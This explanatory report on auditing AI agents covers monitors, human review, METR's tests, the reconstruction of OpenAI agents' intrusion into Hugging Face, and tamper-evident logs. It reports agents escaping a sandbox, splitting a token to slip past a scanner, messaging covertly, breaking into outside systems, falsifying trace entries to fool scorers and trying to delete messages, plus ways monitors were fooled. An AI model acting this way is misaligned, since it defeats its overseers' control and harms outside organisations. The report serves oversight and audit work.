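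Readers make mistakes too, so some of the traces they receive should contain planted violations. Pistillo and colleagues propose a broader version, in which testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and count how many got past both the monitors and the people reviewing their output. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the test organisers know.

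Pistillo and his co-authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that runs such tests for AI companies, so they have an interest in the proposal. But they identify a real gap. Apollo has planted failures in agent traces to test automatic reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work. Even a good result would probably overstate the reviewers' reliability, because people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

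OpenAI would need both to plant flaws and to read a random sample. Planting flaws measures how often the system catches the kinds of violation that testers anticipated. Reading a random sample can reveal violations nobody anticipated, if they are common enough to appear in it and the reader recognises them.

### Models that judge their own kind

OpenAI uses one of its own models to monitor agents that also run on its models. Critics objected that a model which had begun to scheme might not report itself. They also pointed out that companies monitor agents because they don't fully trust the models, and the monitor is one of those models.

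Related models may also make the same mistakes without any intention to deceive. A model that would encode a blocked command to finish a job may also rate this behavior as acceptable when it reviews another agent's trace.

OpenAI's researcher accepted that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He thought the most powerful models should still, on balance, do most of the monitoring, and said that in practice several different monitors, including older models, review every trace. He said the main problem OpenAI had seen was agents fixating on completing the task, or on appearing to complete it. It is not obvious that a monitor would collude with an agent that behaves this way.

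Using several monitors helps to the extent that they miss different violations. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of violations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If half of each monitor's misses are violations that none of the three can detect, all three will miss about 10%, and adding more monitors of the same kind will hardly help.

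Older OpenAI models probably add some variety, but they may share much of their training with newer ones. A model from another developer would be more independent, though OpenAI would have to let it read confidential code. Testers can measure how often monitors miss the same violations by planting a few hundred and recording which ones each monitor misses.

### A pause, and a monitor that can interrupt

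In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with an agent that caused harm before anyone could review a finished trace. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually gave up and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it.

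In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran, and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but a review after the run could not have made the result private again, because other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it.

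In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner had no whole token to detect. The refund agent's two payments of £90 got past the shop's limit in much the same way. But the coding model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole sequence would have had strong evidence of the evasion.

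OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions while the agent is still working. The March monitor also received whole traces, but only after the agent had finished. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

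This arrangement is quick, but it gives the decision to the person who wants the task finished. A user who has dismissed three false alarms in a day may dismiss the next alarm without reading it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by recording every pause and having someone else check a sample of those that users overrode.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gave no counts, and it had developed the safeguards after studying failures of this kind. The model also doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so the old and new results are not exactly comparable.

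The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines under its user's account and tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines. Neither action seems to have done much damage. An auditor who rated actions by the damage they could have done would probably rate at least the first as more severe.

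OpenAI said that the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it had since been tuning them to interrupt people less. Such changes can make a monitor miss more, so the same tests need to be rerun after each one. OpenAI also said that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack the next day. Both statements may be accurate, since the first concerned the model's use by staff and the second concerned agents in evaluations, but readers could easily have taken the first as reassurance about OpenAI's agents in general.

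### From alert to shutdown

In August, after the attack, OpenAI said it was using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning so that it could intervene sooner. The following month, according to Charnock and colleagues, it reported results showing that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Faster detection does not by itself ensure that an agent is stopped quickly. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

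The whole sequence took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, and the agent had a reviewer for almost 90% of that time. A monitor that raised the alert instantly would have saved at most 15 minutes. The reviewer may have needed time to understand what the agent was doing, or may have lacked the authority to stop the run. OpenAI could shorten this stage by letting reviewers pause a run before investigating, though false alerts would then interrupt some work. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the total time as the sum of the intervals from action to alert, from alert to review, and from review to remedy.

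The number of alerts can also rise suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, five times the number of moderate alerts that OpenAI's monitor raised in five months. People at Anthropic review about 50 traces a week, and at that pace they would need nearly two years to clear the backlog. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough.

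Anthropic's monitor flags about 100,000 traces a week on its most-used internal platform, and software filters and summarises them before people read those 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that people read at most about one trace in a million. Anthropic's figure counts flags before filtering, while OpenAI's counts alerts that had reached a moderate level, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave far more often. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic concedes it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. A violation that the monitor flags can therefore still be lost in filtering or summarising before anyone reads it.

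### METR's tests of company monitors

The best outside evidence on monitors like these comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used them. METR concludes in its own summary, the *Progress Report* (2026), that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool it.

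METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small one. The agents could not have hidden a large one if the company had actively investigated, or kept one running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

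A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by acting as a hostile agent, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. According to an outside summary, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the weaknesses he found included overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that the monitoring did not cover. Charnock and colleagues add that the monitors missed agents launched by other agents, and that changing one setting could cause traffic to be misclassified and probably escape monitoring. A test of how accurately the monitor reads traces would not have found these last two faults, because the traces never reached the monitor.

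But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, an advantage a real agent would not have had. METR thought the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes and brainstorming. It also found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. This supports the argument by OpenAI's researcher that an agent would give itself away while planning.

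The evidence is somewhat dated, because METR studied the models of February and March, before OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. The three-week test took place at Anthropic, so it can't establish how easily an agent could fool OpenAI's monitor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work inside the company continuously, test the live monitor, examine alert queues and past incident records, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. With that access, an evaluator could also select the 3,000 unflagged traces from OpenAI's records instead of relying on the company to do so.

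## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion from logs

Outside evaluators examined OpenAI's traces in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages and reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack, according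 to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

The intrusion, which also prompted Anthropic's review, is an unusually good case for judging what can be established from logs. This is because two companies held separate records of the same events, and outside investigators measured how complete one set was.

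### Alerts at both companies

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. The software flagged the intrusion by connecting several of those signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents' malicious uploads began early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it probably did so on the Monday, after the agents had spent a weekend spreading through its systems.

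Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend had slowed its response, although the disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert or how long it took before someone looked at it.

OpenAI had noticed related behaviour more than six weeks before the attack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes these signals.

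| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
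| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded Artifactory until it went down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts | Investigated, then stopped ExploitGym |

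The responders in June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the people leading incident response in early July did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests, and by the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new board that worked differently.

The leaders could have learned from a good escalation record of the June alert that agents were communicating and who had let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the responders fairly, an auditor would also need to know how many harmless alerts they handled in the same weeks.

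Wijk and colleagues searched the traces for agents that tried to alert a person. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the other agents.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own records, but the overlap between the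 two sets of records made the attacker's identity fairly clear within a day.

### Whether a sample would have found the message board

A random sample of traces might have revealed the message board before the attack. By the time the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. If OpenAI had launched 40,000 agents, those 533 would have been 1.3% of them, and a sample of 60 traces would have had a 55% chance of including at least one of theirs.

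The traces were hard to read by hand because many ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person would need 3,000 hours to read sixty traces of that length and would finish months after the attack ended.

OpenAI could have sampled the contents of Artifactory with much less effort. The section that the agents used as a board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that the agents were passing to each other. On first inspection, Wijk and colleagues thought fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package store. If the proportions were similar before the attack, a person who read 20 random entries would probably have seen at most one or two normal ones. As with Anthropic's test environments, the fault was far more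 common in the shared infrastructure than in the runs.

### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face's first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events. On 27 July, it published a longer timeline of about 17,600 actions grouped into 6,280 clusters. noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives daily counts.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
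|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's computing clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

Two-thirds of the actions took place at the weekend. More than a quarter took place on the Thursday and Friday, before the agents had run anything on Hugging Face's servers, so its own systems probably did not record most of those. The security company HiddenLayer says that Hugging Face combined its own logs with agent logs recovered from a poorly secured machine elsewhere on the internet, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. If the agents had wiped that machine, the first two days would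 be much harder to reconstruct.

Hugging Face decoded the log with analysis agents, programs in which a language model reads the events and decides what to look at next. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It gave no error rate for the agents' work, and the later investigation at OpenAI found that models make many mistakes when reading such records.

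Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI until OpenAI gave them access to its model without the filters. Auditors who may have to read the log of an attack should choose a model in advance and test that it will not refuse the task.

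### What Hugging Face's logs could not show

On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but did not know which model was behind the attack. Its logs also did not directly record the agent's motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, which is a reasonable inference from its actions alone.

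The logs could also mislead an investigator about the intrusion's purpose. HiddenLayer reports that both companies described it as an attempt to cheat on the test, and from outside it looked like a search for the answers. OpenAI's traces included the agents' reasoning, which suggested a different emphasis. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. They hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. An investigator who tried to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive.

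Statements about what did not happen depend on how complete the logs are. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with cybersecurity tests, as Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly points out that data could have left the company even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying. Likewise, the figure of 17,600 includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. The agents spent part of the last day cleaning up, and the number of missing actions can't be worked out from that figure.

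The period covered also matters. The timeline starts on 9 July, so it leaves out activity that OpenAI reports from late May, when its agents used access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and created a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion, but a reader who had only Hugging Face's count would not know about it.

Outsiders can check part of the timeline without help from either company because the agents left files in public repositories. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 of them. These files can confirm that the agents held particular data, but they are poor evidence of what the agents did elsewhere.

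### How outside investigators got the traces

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they value at roughly $400,000.

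On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 traces and then about 200 more. It had chosen these roughly 285 traces by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This was a sensible start because it quickly produced relevant traces. But such a search can't be relied on to find agents that did something OpenAI did not yet know about, and it could easily miss agents that planned the attack or built tools for it without accessing Hugging Face themselves.

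The investigators could test the selection because they also had a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of those agents were in the 285 traces. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. A sample of 15 shows little more than that a lot was missing, since six out of 15 is compatible with a true share from about 16% to 68%.

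OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It matched 25% of those to the 285 traces, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% to allow for authors the search had missed. The investigators had therefore based their conclusions on less than a third of the relevant activity.

The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because collecting the rest would take substantial time, and the investigators agreed on condition that they could describe the gap. After confirming the size of the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 more traces. These were the ExploitGym traces from 7 to 13 July, by either of the two models involved, that contained the message board's name. This brought the total, including the earlier set,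 to about 1,300.

The larger set corrected some mistakes. During the first two visits, the investigators thought a recurring word on the board was the name of a project phase. On the third, they discovered it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

### Putting times on the actions

The traces had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators could not tell which agent had done something first and which had copied it.

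They searched the traces for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its machine for the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. They then spaced the steps between those moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at its 100th step and 14:30 at its 160th, they would date the 120th step to 14:10. The method treats every step between two known times as equally long, so one slow command can make the estimated times inaccurate.

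To check the results, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and compared the two. In about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time, 90% were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, though, so most of the trials tested times that had other known times close by.

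The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had found times for ten of these in the trace, and those were correct to within a few seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and those were correct to within a few minutes. This check is more independent because OpenAI's answers came from a different record, but it is small. Ten good estimates out of ten are compatible with as many as a quarter of all such estimates being badly wrong. The investigators expect some of the times, especially near the beginning or end of a trace, to be wrong by hours.

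Times with errors of up to a minute are accurate enough to show that the attack escalated on 11 July, but not accurate enough for many audits. In the shop's refund entry, for example, the supervisor approved the payment 25 seconds before the agent made it, and an auditor working from such times could not tell which came first. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have saved the investigators most of this work.

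### Sampling messages to find missing traces

On the third visit, the investigators again used the message board to test whether their traces were complete. Reading the 1,300 traces, however closely, could not have shown that others were missing. The same principle applies in the PCAOB's example of unrecorded purchases.

The agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit them on the board, and about 87% of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of fewer than 6,000 files. A random sample of entries would have consisted mostly of these pieces, with the largest files counted thousands of times. The investigators therefore set the files aside and drew 100 messages from the roughly 63,000 that remained, limited to those sent between 7 and 13 July.

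For each message, an analysis agent searched all the traces for the action that produced it. It found the action for 93 of the 100 messages. For six others, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the trace ended too early or a restart of the agent's machine wiped part of the record. It could not trace the remaining message to an author.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the traces captured a little over 90% of it. The sample supports these as best estimates, but both are uncertain. The traces captured 93 of the 100 sampled items, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. One of the 100 had an unknown author, so the known agents' share of the activity could be as low as about 95%. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had erased 3% to 4% of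 the agents' activity, which is consistent with the sample.

The investigators used the sample to estimate how much of the evidence they had, not how often agents misbehaved. A sample of 100 items was enough because they needed only a rough percentage, but it would have been almost useless for finding a handful of break-ins among 141,006 runs. Once they knew that the traces were nearly complete, they could use software to search all of them for particular behaviour and put some trust in a negative result.

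The shop's auditor could do the same with 100 refunds drawn at random from the payment processor's records. If 93 were in the agent's log, a test of every entry in the log would cover only about 93% of the refunds.

The test at OpenAI has some weaknesses that the shop's would not. The refund agent cannot alter the processor's records, but the agents at OpenAI wrote the messages on the board themselves, and some tried to edit or delete them. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. If an agent deleted its messages and its trace was also missing, the test would not reveal the loss.

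Agents also communicated elsewhere, including in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. An agent that took part in the attack without posting on the board could be missing from both the sample and the traces.

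### False entries and unreliable readers

The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the traces. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scoring program, not people. But an earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified entries, and the later one missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified entries. Careful falsification would be even harder to find. The investigators argue that if agents had falsified entries carefully, there should also be cases of middling quality, and they saw none. This argument is fair, but it assumes that the agents would have left their intermediate attempts in the record.

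To catch false entries in an agent's trace, an auditor can compare it with a record from the other end of the action. If the trace shows one request and Hugging Face's server log shows another, the server log is more credible. Reading the trace more closely wouldn't be enough, since a false entry may look the same as a true one. A tamper-evident log would show later changes to an entry, but not whether it was false when the agent produced it.

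The investigators also had doubts about their analysis agents, which were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators relied on these agents because the traces were too long for three people to read. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The figure of about 700 attackers also comes from a model's classification of the traces.

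GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that its analyses often favored the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face repository. The first analysis did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but they could not rule out deliberate deception.

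Using a model from another developer would have lowered this risk, and planting known cases would have let the investigators measure how often the readers made mistakes. They had little time for either. They ran 12 searches over the full set of traces and lacked time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

The analysis, including the work on the message board, cost $400,000 for 1,300 traces, or about $300 per trace. Reading ten million ordinary traces at that price would cost $3 billion. Ordinary traces are presumably far shorter, and OpenAI's routine monitor checks each one for fewer things. Even so, the cost is a reason to reserve this kind of reconstruction for serious incidents.

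### The terms of access

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out the earlier misconduct in May, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the company had handled the incident.

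These exclusions cover much of what an auditor would most want to know. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the agreed period, but almost all the traces the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. It was also not their job to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication. The account of who knew what before the attack therefore comes from OpenAI. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

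OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so the published report paraphrases some of the rest. OpenAI removed details of the main model's training and part of the method for estimating how much activity restarts had erased, so an outsider can't fully repeat that calculation. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down, and had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves.

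Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to what OpenAI still had not disclosed. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. A criminal investigation might take years, but prosecutors could demand records that the investigators could only request.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement and call it an excellent precedent. They think it is very valuable for outsiders to arrive early, while a company is still working out what happened. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted traces with them, answered their questions and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues also negotiated a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text says so.

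The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The findings that rest on counts and tests probably deserve full weight, and a little less should go to the report's tone and emphasis, on which OpenAI also commented.

Early access produced better evidence here. The investigators warned in their first draft that they could not tell how complete their data was, and showed in their second that most of the relevant activity was missing. A measured gap is harder for a company to ignore than a general complaint about access, and OpenAI responded to this one within days, though it was free to refuse. A stronger agreement, signed before any incident, would require the company to preserve its logs, let the investigators choose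 the period and the traces, and limit redactions to categories that both sides had listed in advance.

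## Logs that show whether they have been altered

The investigators at OpenAI could not rule out that agents had deleted messages before anyone copied the message board. In a tamper-evident log, a later edit or deletion leaves an inconsistency that an auditor can find. The method requires few enough computing resources to use on every action an agent takes.

### Three refunds in a chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can find different data that gives the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

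A toy hash function, for example, could multiply the previous hash stored in the entry by 31, add the refund in pounds, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Refund | Previous hash stored in the entry | Hash of this entry | New hash if someone changes £180 to £90 and repairs the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 000 | 040 | 040 |
| 2 | £180 | 040 | 420 | 330 |
| 3 | £65 | 420 | 085 | 295 |

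Suppose nobody approved the £180 refund, and someone at the shop hides this by changing the amount to £90, below the £100 limit. Entry 2 now has the hash 330, but entry 3 still stores 420, so a check fails. Changing the stored value to 330 makes entry 3's hash 295, which no longer matches the value stored in entry 4. To hide the edit, the person must recompute every later entry.

The toy function would be useless in practice because a refund of £1,180 also gives 420. Agent logs typically use SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible hashes, so nobody could find a match by trying other amounts.

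A chain on its own has two weaknesses. No later entry stores the last entry's hash, so someone can change or delete the last entry without breaking a link. Anyone who can write to the whole log can also change earlier entries and recompute the hashes so that every link still matches. At about 48 microseconds per entry, rebuilding a log of 10,000 entries this way would take about half a second.

### Stopping the operator from rebuilding the chain

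Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild a log after altering it. The recording software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the refund agent holds the private key, it can rewrite its log and sign it again. A gateway that relays the agent's tool calls can instead hold the key, write the entries, and send them to append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes to old ones.

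Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Their scale needs a further level for cases where the auditor doubts the operator. The shop owns the gateway, the key and the storage, so its staff could rebuild the chain from entry 2, sign everything again and discard the original, and the new log would pass every check.

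To rule this out, the shop can regularly give its latest hash to someone else, for example by emailing it to its outside auditor every evening. The shop then can't rewrite an earlier day's entries without contradicting a hash the auditor already has, but it can still rewrite entries made since the last email. The auditor should ask about any evening when no hash arrives, because a delay gives the shop more time to make changes.

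The shop could also use a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time, or publish the hash in a public append-only log or on a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to trust. It says a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for internal audits. The shop and its auditor have already agreed to work together, so the evening email is probably enough for them.

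### Tests of two recorders

For each event, the recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the proposed action, its approval, and the policy checks. It also stores the exact command that ran, the command's effects, the documents and tool outputs the agent used, hashes of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task.

After every 100 events, the software hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The software combines the root with the one from the previous batch and publishes the result. An auditor can then check one refund with about seven other hashes, without seeing any other customer's refund. The recorder can also encrypt each event separately, so the shop could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand.

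The researchers added the protections one at a time and tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

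The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event. Batches caught those too, assuming the attacker left the batch hashes unchanged. An operator who also rebuilt the batch hashes would have produced a different version of the log, which only the published hashes detected. The recorder raised no false alarms. Having only ten trials per cell is less of a weakness here than in tests of anomaly detectors, because the broken link is a mathematical consequence of changing the log.

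The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. About one event in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds, when a batch closed. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent and found a smaller overhead of about 14 microseconds.

Publishing in smaller batches costs more but leaves less recent history exposed. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events unpublished. The researchers estimate that publishing 100,000 events in such batches would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would reduce the maximum delay to ten seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. These figures assume particular fees, and the researchers did not run a comparison with a timestamping authority.

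Separate fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers planted the event and wrote the queries themselves, so an investigator would probably gain less in a real case.

The main results in *Auditable Agents* show that a company can add signed logging without slowing an agent much, but not how well the log would reveal tampering. Nian and colleagues use a tool called Aegis to show that such logging is practical. Aegis writes signed and chained entries with each call's inputs, output, time and policy decision, and records allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states. It worked with 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected. These attacks targeted the agent's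 tools, and the main results include no attempt to alter the log.

Aegis's median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is much longer than the flight recorder's, but it includes a network round trip and the policy check. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed all the tools behind their evidence and that independent replication would strengthen it.

They also describe a way to recover some information when logs are missing. Each agent's text contains a hidden statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right key can use to work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. With all agent identifiers removed, it attributed about 22% to 24% correctly, compared with 4% or less for the alternatives. This might help an auditor trace a misleading paragraph in a joint report to the agent that wrote it, but it could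 not establish whether the shop paid a refund.

### A proposed common format

Auditors could use the same software to check different companies' logs if the logs shared a format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with hash chains and optional signatures. In the paper's example, an agent sends a payment of £500, and a separate gateway writes six records: the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, the decision to approve, the payment and the end of the session.

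For high-risk systems, the format requires one record before any payment and another after it. A record written only afterwards can't show that a check came first. The software labels each record as written before or after the action, but a faulty or dishonest recorder could mislabel it. A timestamp from an outside authority would be better evidence. Sharif estimates that getting one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for hashing and signing, and recommends requesting timestamps in batches.

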